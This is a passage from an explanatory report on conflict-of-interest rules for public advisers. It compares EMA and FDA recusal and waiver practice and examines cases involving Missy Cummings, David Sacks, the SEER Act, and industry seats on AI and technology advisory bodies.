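The European Medicines Agency (2024) adopted its current policy in December 2024, after rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, and has applied it since 1 May 2025. Officials consider the type of interest, how recently it ended and what the expert would do for the agency. Direct interests include jobs, consultancy, shares, patents and personal fees. Indirect interests include running a company's clinical trial, receiving company money through an institution and having a close relative with a direct interest.

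The policy's annexes set out these factors in a grid. The table below simplifies the part on drug companies. A rapporteur is the member who leads the assessment of a medicine, and an investigator is responsible for a company's clinical trial at a hospital or other site.

| Interest in a drug company | Committee member | Rapporteur | Committee chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job, consultancy or shares | Closed | Closed | Closed |
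| Job or general consultancy that ended within three years | Stays out of the company's medicines | Cannot lead on the company's medicines | Closed |
| Investigator now | Stays out of that medicine and others for the same condition | Cannot lead on those medicines | Closed |
| Investigator, or consultant on one product, within the past three years | Stays out of that medicine | Cannot lead on that medicine or others for the same condition | Closed |
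| Close relative's current job, consultancy or shares | Stays out of the company's medicines | Cannot lead on the company's medicines | Hands over the chair for the company's medicines |
| Company grant to the expert's institution | Open | Cannot lead on the company's medicines | Hands over the chair for the company's medicines |
| Shares sold, or grant or relative's interest ended | Open | Open | Open |

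The restrictions increase with the power of the role. A doctor who helped run a company's trial of a medicine two years ago can sit on a committee if she stays out of its work on that medicine, but she cannot chair the committee. Advisory groups are slightly more open than the main committees. A current consultant on one product may join an advisory group if she stays out of work on that product and on others for the same condition.

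The European Medicines Agency bars experts who own shares of any value in a drug or device company. Diversified funds that someone else manages are exempt in Europe too. The cardiologist with $12,000 in Alder could advise the FDA on Alder's own pacemaker, but she could do no work at all for the European agency until she sold her shares. She could then start at once, whereas a former employee of a drug company faces restrictions for three years. The difference is defensible because selling shares ends the incentive, but friendships and loyalties remain after someone leaves a job. However, the agency must rely on the expert not to buy the shares back.

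The cooling-off period does not apply to every past tie. On the scientific committees for medicines, a past job at a device company brings no restriction, but a current one bars the member from every role. In the group that deals with shortages of medical devices, the three-year restrictions apply to former employees of device companies but not of drug companies. A member who intends to work for a company must tell the agency immediately, even before signing a contract, and the agency then excludes her from all its activities. US law excludes advisers only from matters that affect the prospective employer.

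Universities and hospitals needed separate rules because some now develop and make medicines. The agency may treat a hospital unit that manufactures medicines like a drug company, while the rest of the hospital still counts as a research organisation. Someone who works elsewhere in the hospital can serve as an adviser but is recused from the hospital's own applications.

When the few people with the necessary knowledge all have conflicts, the agency can invite one as an expert witness. The witness gives evidence in writing or in person and may attend only the part of the meeting when the company is present and can also ask questions. The committee then deliberates alone, so the witness provides information, which is often all the committee needs from a specialist, but has no say in the conclusion.

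Outsiders can predict this system's results fairly well, because the agency publishes the grid, the declarations and, in its minutes, the restrictions it applied. This predictability comes with some rigidity, since a few hundred euros of shares bar an adviser from the same roles as a few hundred thousand. The FDA can take amounts into account, but outsiders cannot check how it does so. GAO found that the FDA withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019, including a 10-step procedure for deciding them, and had not published a replacement by March 2026. A 2012 law requires the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews members' interests.

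### What stepping aside involves

In the narrowest form of recusal, a member joins the discussion but abstains from the vote. This achieves little on an advisory committee, where a respected specialist may persuade colleagues before anyone votes. It would not satisfy section 208 either, because giving advice or a recommendation already counts as taking part.

Recusal from an agenda item is more common and more effective. The member leaves for the discussion and the vote, then returns for the next subject. At the European Medicines Agency, a restricted member takes no part in the discussion, the final deliberations or the vote on the medicine concerned. If a company has given a grant to the chair's institution, someone else chairs when the committee considers that company's medicines. Recusal by item works well for a committee that considers several products in a day.

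An FDA committee often meets to discuss a single product, so a member with a conflict involving that product usually has to miss the whole meeting. The agency can then look for a replacement or do without one. If the absent member was the only specialist in the disease and is not replaced, the committee loses that expertise, and the others may rely more on the company's own experts.

The broadest form of recusal covers all of a company's affairs for a set period, or for as long as the tie lasts. It suits former employees and full-time advisers, who might otherwise deal with the company in many different files. It also needs the most policing, because an adviser can influence a company's case in informal conversation. Under the US regulations, officials disqualify themselves by not participating, and they usually need not put anything in writing. In one example, an Education Department employee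 realises during a meeting that the discussion affects her husband's subcontract. She leaves and tells her supervisor, which she may do orally. This is practical, but an auditor might later find no record that she had a conflict or that she left.

### Missy Cummings and Tesla

In October 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, appointed Missy Cummings as its senior adviser for safety. Cummings was an engineering professor at Duke University who studied how people work with automated machines. She had publicly criticised Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which NHTSA was investigating. She was also a director of Veoneer, which supplied carmakers with driver-assistance sensors and software. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained on Twitter that she was biased against the company, and Tesla supporters petitioned against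 her appointment.

US law treats the directorship and the criticism differently. While Cummings remained a director, section 208 would have barred her from particular matters that affected Veoneer's finances. The exemption for industry-wide matters would not have helped, because she was advising the agency directly rather than as a member of an advisory committee. Resigning would lift that bar, except for any shares she kept, but Veoneer would remain a covered relationship for a year. Her criticism of Tesla was not a financial interest, so it could matter only under the appearance test, as one of the other circumstances that might make a reasonable person doubt her impartiality.

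Cummings left Veoneer's board and appears to have stayed out of matters involving Tesla while she was at NHTSA. If so, her recusal probably went further than section 208 required. It made it harder for Tesla to argue that a declared critic had prejudged the Autopilot investigation, but it also kept the agency from using her knowledge of automated driving in one of its most important cases. If a company can get a critic excluded by complaining loudly enough, other companies have good reason to do the same, and experts who hope to advise a regulator are better off keeping quiet about what they find. A regulator can avoid this by treating published criticism as an opinion rather than a conflict of interest, as the National Academies do.

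### How often advisers step aside

The FDA issued 496 invitations to members for the 17 opioid meetings from 2018 to 2025 that GAO reviewed. Members stepped aside, or the FDA excluded them, 15 times (3.0 per cent of invitations). The FDA also granted seven appearance authorisations (1.4 per cent) and one waiver (0.2 per cent). If each of these cases concerned a different invitation, 23 invitations (4.6 per cent) raised a problem, and the adviser took part anyway in eight of those cases.

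Other committees in the FDA's drug centre had 123 recusals from 2,566 invitations between June 2018 and the end of the 2024 fiscal year, a rate of 4.8 per cent. The rate was 8.5 per cent for the cancer drug committee and 0.9 per cent for the non-prescription drug committee. Appearance authorisations do not seem unusually common at the opioid meetings either. They averaged about 0.4 per meeting, compared with roughly 0.5 across the agency between 2008 and 2014, according to research that GAO cites. The agency granted 123 such authorisations in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, 87 of them to members of drug centre committees.

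A recusal rate of 3 per cent could mean that the FDA chooses its advisers well. Staff who know that a specialist consults for the company may never invite her, so she would not appear in the figures. The rate could also mean that the checks miss conflicts, because the FDA relies on what members disclose. Or it could reflect the exemptions, since an adviser with $14,000 of shares in the company under review does not need a waiver and would not count as a recusal. The cancer committee's high rate could mean that more of its members have industry ties, or that its members report them more carefully.

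The FDA's method of counting recusals adds to the uncertainty. Its annual reports count people it contacted who did not take part because of a potential financial conflict, without separating those who withdrew from those officials excluded. One person with a lasting tie could account for several of the 15 cases. Outsiders would learn more from totals showing how many members declared an interest in the product or a competitor and what officials decided in those cases. The FDA could publish these totals without naming anyone.

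## Waivers that let an adviser with a conflict take part

Officials can issue a written waiver of the section 208 ban on advisers taking part in matters that affect their own finances. The FDA issued one to let a doctor sit on a committee for one meeting in January 2025. Later that year the White House published two for an investor helping to set national policy on AI and cryptocurrency. All three had the same legal basis, although the advisers' financial interests and jobs were very different.

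### The two legal grounds

Under section 208(b)(1), an official can grant a waiver to any executive branch employee whose financial interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's services. For special government employees on advisory committees, the official can instead grant a waiver under section 208(b)(3) after finding that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict.

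The need test can allow a larger stake because a member's rare expertise counts in their favour. In *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, the Democratic lawmakers Warren and Stansbury (2025) call it the more lenient of the two.

The official who appoints the adviser, or a delegate, decides whether to grant a waiver. That official consults the Office of Government Ethics, which has no veto. So the agency judging how serious the conflict is also chose the adviser and would have to manage without her if it refused the waiver.

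Agencies must generally make waivers available to the public, and the FDA has stricter duties. According to GAO, the FDA must disclose the type, nature and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. It posts waivers online, and an official reads out the details at the meeting. A member who accepts a waiver therefore gives up much of the privacy that the FDA's confidential forms provide, and some members may prefer to step aside.

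### How the FDA came to grant few waivers

Two studies, one by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and one by James Cooper and Joseph Golec, found that waivers on the FDA's drug committees became less frequent between 1997 and the early 2010s. Both studies, which GAO reviewed, linked the decline after late 2008 to a 2007 law that capped the number of waivers the agency could grant.

The cap limited the ratio of waivers to seats at committee meetings. GAO gives the limit as 95 per cent in fiscal year 2008, falling by five percentage points a year to 75 per cent in 2012. These were presumably percentages of the earlier rate, because a cap of 95 per cent of all seats would have had no practical effect.

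The cap may not be the only reason waivers fell. Guidance that the FDA issued in 2008 could also have reduced them. It took staff through ten steps, from identifying a financial conflict to weighing it against the need for the member. Waivers did not become common again after Congress removed the cap in 2012. From fiscal year 2015 to 2024, the share of meeting participants with waivers ranged from zero to almost 4 per cent a year. A cap is also a crude tool because it counts a waiver for slightly too many shares the same as one for a large consulting contract.

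The FDA withdrew the ten-step guidance in 2019, intending to update it for the 2012 law and other policy changes. Officials told GAO in July 2025 that a draft replacement was under review, but the FDA had still not published it in March 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, agreed with GAO that the agency should set a timetable for the replacement and meanwhile explain how it decides on waivers. Without that explanation, outsiders can read each waiver but cannot tell why the FDA gave one member a waiver and excluded another.

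According to GAO, the FDA granted 24 waivers to members of its cancer drug committee between June 2018 and September 2024. Eight other committees in the drug centre received between one and six each, and nine received none.

The cancer committee's total partly reflects how often it met. It had 24 waivers from 673 invitations, a rate of 3.6 per cent. The rate was higher on the committee for gastrointestinal drugs, at 5.8 per cent (six waivers from 104 invitations), and on the pharmacy compounding committee, at 6.1 per cent (five from 82). Across all the drug committees that did not deal with opioids, the FDA granted 51 waivers and counted 123 recusals. If each recusal involved a real conflict, members with conflicts took part about three times in ten.

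### The waiver for a January 2025 meeting

On 10 January 2025, the FDA's committee on anaesthetics and pain drugs discussed condoliase, an injection for leg pain caused by a herniated disc in the lower back. The FDA had invited Dr John Kirkpatrick as a temporary voting member. He owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing companies. The exemption for shares in a company's competitors only covers holdings up to $25,000, so he needed a waiver to take part.

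The FDA granted the waiver under section 208(b)(1). It found that the adviser's interest was not substantial enough to affect his integrity, partly because the two holdings together made up less than 5 per cent of his investments outside property. Those investments must therefore have been worth more than $500,000. The agency also said that his expertise was necessary in the interest of public health, although need is the central question only under section 208(b)(3). It posted the waiver before the meeting, and an official explained it at the start.

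This is a fairly mild case. The waiver covered one meeting about one product. Everyone in the room could work out that Kirkpatrick's shares might gain if the committee opposed the new drug, so they could be more careful with any criticism he made of it.

The need for the waiver is harder to judge. If the exemption applied to both companies, he could have got below the limit by selling at most half of his shares. The FDA could also have invited him as a guest speaker, so that he could share his knowledge with the committee without voting.

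### What David Sacks sold and what he kept

Before David Sacks became White House adviser on AI and crypto, he asked to keep working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, and the president's team agreed. He was a general partner there, so section 208 covered the firm's investments as well as his own.

Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). They kept stakes in private crypto companies, which are difficult to sell quickly. These stakes made up under 3.8 per cent of Sacks's total investment assets, according to a White House figure quoted in a letter from Warren to OGE (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks also kept interests in two investment vehicles that held digital assets or might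 buy them later.

On 5 March 2025, White House counsel David Warrington waived Sacks's conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability" concerning the digital asset industry, as The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar* reported. That phrase covers rules and policies for a whole industry, but not a contract or investigation involving one company. The White House acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but reasoned that those investments were too small a part of his wealth to matter.

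The second waiver dealt with AI. Axios reported in June 2025 that the White House had posted it online and that Sacks was selling his stakes in companies such as Meta and xAI. Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, says the White House issued the waiver in June, but The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) dates both waivers to March. If the Times is right, the public waited at least ten weeks to read this one.

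According to the Times, Sacks still held 20 crypto investments and 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, either directly or through Craft. The White House had listed 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Forty-one of the companies had "AI" in their names. The White House wrote that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business in any material way, but that many probably would.

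The Times's count is broad, because almost any software company can advertise an AI feature without depending on AI policy. But the White House's forecast weakens its own classification. Section 208 can cover effects that are years away, so a business that will probably depend on AI soon may already matter.

Craft's stake in BitGo is an example of what the crypto waiver allowed. Craft owned 7.8 per cent of the company, which would have been worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. BitGo works with issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant price. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a law regulating stablecoins, and after Congress passed it, BitGo advertised that its service fitted the new rules perfectly. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, replied that the act contained "no specific benefit for BitGo". That may be true, but a company can still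 gain a great deal from a law that treats its competitors the same way.

### The critics and the replies

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. The comparison is legally loose, because a valid waiver makes participation lawful rather than forgiving an offence. Her criticism of the analysis is stronger, because the public filings did not give the value of his remaining crypto and AI stakes or the dates of the sales, so outsiders could not check whether the stakes were small.

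Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. Hoffman called the conflict of interest story false. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told The New York Times that Sacks had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he sold the conflicting interests or received a waiver. The White House also said he had sold or begun selling more than 99 per cent of the holdings that could raise a concern.

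These replies are good evidence that Sacks gave up a lot, but they do not show how much he could gain from what he kept. The 99 per cent figure also depends on which companies the White House counted.

OGE's part in this is also unclear. Sacks said the office had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Hoffman said it had decided that Sacks should sell his investments in some types of AI company but not others. In the crypto waiver, the White House said only that it had consulted OGE and that the decision was within its own discretion. In May 2025, Warren asked OGE what it had advised and when, including whether the consultation came before or after President Trump fired the office's Senate-confirmed director, which he did a month before the crypto waiver. A finding of no conflicts is also hard to reconcile with the waivers, since an official needs a waiver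 only for an interest that would otherwise be disqualifying.

The best argument for the arrangement is that it puts someone who understands the technology in government. Shontell (2025) argued in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* that this was probably worth some benefit to Sacks and his friends. Sacks told her that Washington was full of think-tank intellectuals with little experience of how the industry works.

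Industry experience is a good reason to hire people but a weaker reason to let them keep their investments, because Sacks would have had the same experience after selling everything. The harder problem is that stakes in private start-ups can take years to sell, and a partner in an investment firm may turn down a part-time government job if it means leaving the firm. A government that wants such people may have to accept some conflict, but it could still publish the value of the investments they keep.

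### The dispute over 130 days

In September 2025, eight members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked as a special government employee. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office, they calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 29 May if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every weekday.

Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser. The plan was feasible on paper, because a year has about 260 weekdays and half of them is 130. But it left no room for weekend work or for government calls on his days in California, which would count unless the work was trivial. The letter asked for a list of his working days. Outsiders could not check the total without one.

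Sacks announced the end of the role on 26 March 2026, after about 14 months in the post. "We've now used up that time," he told Bloomberg, according to Protos' *Trump crypto czar David Sacks exits role after 130 days*. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role* explains that the limit applies to days worked, not the length of the appointment. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reports that an administration official confirmed his departure and that he had not served the days consecutively. Spread evenly over 14 months, 130 days would come to about two a week. He went on to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers.

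### The waivers compared

| | FDA committee member | David Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interests kept | Shares in two competing companies | 20 crypto investments and 449 AI-related stakes, directly or through Craft |
| Value | $25,000 to $50,000 | Not published |
| Share of his investments | Under 5% | Under 3.8% for private crypto companies |
| Matters covered | One meeting about one drug | Industry-wide crypto policy; a second waiver for AI |
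| Role | One vote on a committee | Advice to the president |
| Stated need | Expertise necessary for public health | "An invaluable asset" to the president's agenda, according to Huston |

The two cases are similar in percentage terms but differ much more in dollar value. Shontell put Sacks's net worth at about $2 billion. If his investment assets were close to that, 3.8 per cent of them would be up to $76 million, roughly 1,500 times the most that Kirkpatrick could have held.

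Measuring a stake against a person's wealth makes some sense, because $50,000 matters less to a billionaire than to most doctors. But $76 million is probably a temptation at any level of wealth, and the public is unlikely to be reassured that the adviser has much more elsewhere. The percentage also reflects what the stakes are worth today, but a young company can multiply in value, and a single policy could raise the value of many crypto or AI companies at once.

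The waivers also differ in how closely the need was tied to a specific task. The FDA wanted a particular doctor for one discussion and could weigh that need against known holdings in two companies. The White House gave Sacks permission to work on policies that nobody had yet written, so it could not know how much each policy would affect his investments, or whether someone without such investments could have done the work equally well. It could have granted a narrower waiver for each major policy as it came up. That would have meant more paperwork, but officials would have had to review his holdings each time.

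### The SEER Act

Warren and Stansbury introduced the SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act, or SEER Act, on 10 April 2025. *Warren, Stansbury, Democratic Leaders Introduce Bill to Rein in Musk* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) presented it mainly as a response to Elon Musk, who was then also a special government employee. Warren and Stansbury also cite Sacks as an example. They estimate that about 97 per cent of the government's roughly 40,000 special government employees sit on advisory committees. Most of the bill's new restrictions apply to the rest and to committee chairs.

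On waivers, U.S. Congress' *SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act of 2025* (2025) would make three main changes:

- OGE would have to agree before an official could grant a special government employee a waiver under section 208(b)(1).
- Chairs and vice chairs of advisory committees could no longer receive waivers under the need test.
- For chairs, vice chairs and people outside committees, agencies would have to post section 208(b)(1) waivers in a searchable online database within 14 days.

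According to the lawmakers' summary, ordinary committee members would not need OGE's agreement, but the bill's text contains no such exception. Read literally, the bill would have required OGE's agreement for Kirkpatrick's waiver. The FDA could probably have avoided that step by using the need test, which would remain open to ordinary members. Sacks could not use the need test as a White House adviser. As a co-chair of the science council, he could currently qualify for it if he serves there as a special government employee, but the bill would end that option.

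Under the bill, most ethics rules for regular staff would apply after 60 days of service, and the ban on outside pay for government work would apply after 130 days, even to someone the government does not pay. A public database would show how many days each special government employee outside the committees had served, which could have settled much of the argument about Sacks.

The bill would also bar committee chairs, and people outside the committees, from working on any identifiable part of a broad policy that would count as a particular matter on its own, if that part affected an outside employer's finances. A separate provision would forbid them official contact with agencies that regulate a large company they own or run. That provision fits Musk well, but it might not cover an investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies, because OGE would still have to define ownership.

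Requiring OGE's agreement would be the biggest change to waivers, because the agency could no longer decide alone. The value of this requirement would depend on who runs OGE, since a president who can dismiss the director and choose an acting replacement may get that agreement easily. The publication rules would be harder to evade, but outsiders could not judge the size of a conflict from a waiver that omitted the value of the investments, even if it was posted within 14 days.

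All of the bill's original sponsors were Democrats. The Senate version went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and the House version to the committees on Oversight and the Judiciary. Congress.wiki's *SEER Act 2025* recorded no progress after the day of introduction.

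## How members are chosen, and seats given to company executives

A public body that chooses its advisers carefully needs fewer conflict-of-interest waivers. Careful selection can also prevent problems that declaring interests cannot fix later, such as an AI policy panel made up entirely of people who sell the technology.

### From the call to the appointment

Some bodies advertise their seats. The FDA publishes requests for nominations, and people may nominate themselves. The European Commission normally has to publish a call for applications before it appoints outside experts to its expert groups, and it recruited the AI Act's scientific panel the same way. Other advisers are invited. The US president picks the members of the presidential science council, and a European Commissioner can name a special adviser, an outsider who advises that Commissioner directly.

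An open call helps officials find candidates beyond their own contacts, whom companies in a small technical field often hire too. But officials still choose among the applicants, and busy specialists may not apply unless somebody asks them to.

Officials then check each candidate's qualifications and interests. GAO's 2004 audit recommended that agencies also ask about candidates' points of view, and that they use practices such as structured interviews and public comment on a proposed list of members. The National Academies must publish the names and short biographies of the members they choose for federal studies and let the public comment. In a public comment, a former colleague may point out a consulting contract that the candidate forgot to declare. Public comment also lets companies attack candidates they dislike, and the campaign against Missy Cummings suggests that some would do so.

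FDA committee members usually serve for up to four years, with staggered terms so that a committee does not lose all its experienced members at once. A special adviser's term can be much shorter. Someone serving for less than a year has less reason to leave a company or sell its shares, so short terms tend to bring in people who keep their ties to companies.

### What "fairly balanced" means

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and the functions the committee has to perform. A committee on drinking water, for example, might need toxicologists and engineers to do the work, and people from both water companies and public health groups to cover the main points of view. The Act also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members.

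Balance is judged across the whole committee, while the conflict rules apply to each member separately, so a committee can satisfy one and fail the other. For example, twelve professors with no investments could all favour lighter regulation. A committee of lobbyists could cover every side of a dispute even though each member has a conflict of interest.

The Act does not define fair balance, require equal numbers, or guarantee a seat to every group with an interest. When an agency sets up a committee by its own choice, federal regulations require it to describe its plan for balance to the General Services Administration, which does not choose the members and cannot veto them.

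Courts have struggled with the balance requirement because they have no obvious way to count points of view. In 1989, a federal appeals court in Washington heard a complaint that the Agriculture Department's committee on microbiological criteria for foods included no consumer advocates. The consumer groups lost 2–1, and each judge wrote a separate opinion. One found the committee balanced enough, another thought the Act gave courts no usable standard, and the third sided with the groups.

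A challenge can succeed when the imbalance is extreme. In October 2020, a federal judge ruled that a Justice Department commission on policing broke the law because all its members came from law enforcement. An agency can probably avoid that outcome by appointing one or two people from outside the dominant group, even if they have little chance of changing the advice. Lawsuits are also slow, so a committee may have nearly finished its report before a judge rules on its membership.

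### The FDA's policy on industry seats

In April 2025, the FDA announced that it would limit employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its advisory committees, "where statutorily allowed". Commissioner Martin Makary said that giving them seats reflected a "cozy relationship" that worried many Americans. Employees could still attend meetings and present their views like anyone else. The agency promised a larger role for patients and caregivers. It also allowed for rare exceptions, such as when the only person with the necessary expertise works for a regulated company, provided that person complies with the ethics rules.

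The phrase about statutes matters because the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 requires a drug industry representative on some panels. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* gives two readings of that requirement. One is that every committee created since 1997 must include an industry representative, so Makary could remove them only from older committees. The other is that the requirement applies to committees that advise on clinical trials or on whether to approve a drug, so a panel on the safety of drugs already on sale would not need one.

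The two readings can lead to opposite results for the same committee. The cancer drug committee existed before 1997, so the FDA could remove its industry member on the first reading. But the committee regularly advises on approvals, so the FDA might have to keep that member on the second reading.

Genevieve Kanter, a public policy scholar at the University of Southern California who has also studied FDA waivers, told BioSpace that she did not expect the new policy of removing industry representatives from the panels to make much difference. These representatives do not vote. Kanter thought the central and perhaps harder problem was the industry ties of the scientific members, which the FDA had not yet addressed. Piller's investigation for *Science* supports her view, since the doctors who later received large sums from drug companies had sat on the panels as independent experts.

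Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, defended the industry seats, though he found the appearance of the arrangement "jarring". He told BioSpace that representatives offer a useful perspective, have little ability to sway the outcome and have no professional or monetary interest in it. He is probably right that their influence is small, but a representative may work for a competitor of the company under review and own its shares.

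Committees may lose some practical advice. Kanter said industry members could explain whether a recommendation was feasible, for example when manufacturing or supplies were a constraint. The company whose drug is under review also attends, but it generally cannot raise such points unless a committee member asks. Patients and caregivers bring a different kind of valuable knowledge because they know what it is like to live with a disease, and some are doctors or researchers. However, they do not usually go through the same screening for scientific expertise. They may also have company ties, since GAO found that drug companies had paid some public speakers' travel costs. If the FDA gives patients more influence, it should ask them about such ties too.

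### Eric Schmidt and the Homeland Security board

Bodies that advise on technology policy have often recruited the kind of member the FDA now wants to limit. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Defense Department on technology, from 2016 to 2020. He also had a role at Google's parent company, Alphabet, for most of that time. During his term, Google worked for the department on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Section 208 might not have covered general advice on how the department should adopt software.

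Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its 15 members included Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, along with senior AI specialists from Microsoft and Google. The commission held closed meetings until a federal judge ruled in June 2020 that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to it. Its final report, in March 2021, urged the government to spend far more on AI.

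CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, though it found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. The weakness was in the rules, which allowed a chairman to invest in an industry while advising the government to support it. The public learned about the investments only after the commission had finished. Appointing executives from competing companies did little to reduce the conflict of interest, because Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could all gain from a larger AI budget even though they compete for government contracts.

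The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had a wider range of members. In April 2024 the department announced 22 members to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Thirteen were company chief executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The other nine included civil rights leaders, a governor, a mayor and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Some of the executives ran companies that mainly use AI rather than develop it, such as Delta Air Lines, and their interests can differ from those of developers. For example, an airline presumably wants AI suppliers to take responsibility when their products fail.

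In November 2024, the department published voluntary guidance, developed with the board, on what cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators should each do. Several board members had therefore helped describe their own companies' responsibilities. This is easier to accept for voluntary guidance than for a binding rule, because the department could only ask the companies to cooperate.

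### The presidential science council of 2026

On 25 March 2026, President Trump announced the first 13 members of his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Oracle had two seats, for Safra Catz and its executive chairman, Larry Ellison. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the heads of two nuclear energy companies also joined. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist.

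Earlier presidents also appointed people from companies, but Taylor shows that their councils had a different mix of members. Eight of the 15 members in Trump's first administration were university scientists. The other seven came from companies, but only two were chief executives, and the rest were heads of research or chief technology officers. Councils under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden followed a similar pattern. The new council can have up to 24 members, and the White House promised more appointments, which could make it more balanced.

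The council's job includes advising on how America can lead in AI, so it needs some members who know the industry. It is less clear why it needs so many company executives and so few researchers. If someone challenged the council's membership in court, the government could argue that the executives suit the functions the council must perform. The challenger could reply that the executives' companies share many views on AI policy, even though they compete.

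The ethics rules for these members depend on whether the president appointed them as special government employees or as representatives, and Taylor does not say which. Section 208 applies to special government employees but not to representatives. Special government employees also have to file disclosure forms, which are normally confidential.

Suppose Huang is a special government employee and the council discusses limits on exports of AI chips. The limits would probably count as a particular matter, because they would focus on a small class of companies that includes Nvidia. The exemption for outside employment might not cover his job, because so few companies make such chips that the limits could have a distinct effect on Nvidia. That exemption would not cover his Nvidia shares, which are worth vastly more than the separate exemption for shares allows. He would have to leave the discussion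 or get a waiver. He could take part in a discussion of how to improve science teaching without a waiver.

Securities law makes up for some of the secrecy. Directors and senior executives of listed US companies must publicly report their holdings of their own company's shares, so anyone can look up Huang's stake in Nvidia. Those reports need not include any stakes he may have in private start-ups. A confidential form would leave the public knowing very little about the financial interests of members like Andreessen, whose firm invests mainly in private companies.

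### The European Commission's AI envoy

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe, a Danish businessman and former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens since 2018. In Germany, a supervisory board oversees a company's managers but does not run its daily business. Siemens makes industrial equipment and software and is one of the companies that could gain most if European factories adopt AI quickly.

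As Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence, Jim Hagemann Snabe was to advise Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, and to write a report. The unpaid role would last until 31 March 2027. It covered data centres, computer chips, language models, cloud services and the use of AI across industry, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He would also contribute to policy on how innovation fits with EU law.

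The timing made the appointment especially controversial. On 7 May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had agreed to relax the AI Act. They postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and moved AI in factory machinery from the Act to separate machinery rules, except where a failure could directly endanger health or safety. Germany led the push for that exemption, and Siemens was among the companies that lobbied hardest for the changes, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. The machinery exemption has since become law, as Antena 3's *Scandal la Comisia Europeană* reported.

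In Haeck (2026), *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, Kim van Sparrentak, who led work on the AI file for the Greens in the European Parliament, said of Siemens that "now they get to decide how we are going to integrate AI". This overstates the appointee's power, since a special adviser does not make decisions, but he could speak directly to the people who do.

On 10 June, The Good Lobby and three other campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and Transparency International EU, asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Their letter, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), put Siemens's lobbying budget in Brussels at 3.5 million euros a year or more and listed ties that the Commission's announcement had not mentioned. The table lists these ties alongside the ones the Commission dealt with.

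| Snabe's tie | Relevance to his work as envoy | What the Commission announced |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of Siemens's supervisory board | AI in factories and machinery | No change |
| Google Cloud advisory board | Cloud services | Membership suspended |
| Board seat at C3.ai, a US company that sells AI software to businesses | AI software for industry | Membership suspended; no mention of his shares, worth over $4 million according to The Good Lobby |
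| Board seat and securities at Bloom Energy | On-site power for data centres | Not mentioned |
| Board seat at Temasek, an investment company | Stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba | Not mentioned |

The different treatment of these ties follows no obvious principle. If advising Google Cloud was too close to his work as envoy, chairing Siemens seems closer. Suspending his C3.ai board seat did not address the shares, which he could presumably have sold. The Commission may have had good reasons for these decisions, but it did not publish them.

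### The safeguards and the Commission's defence

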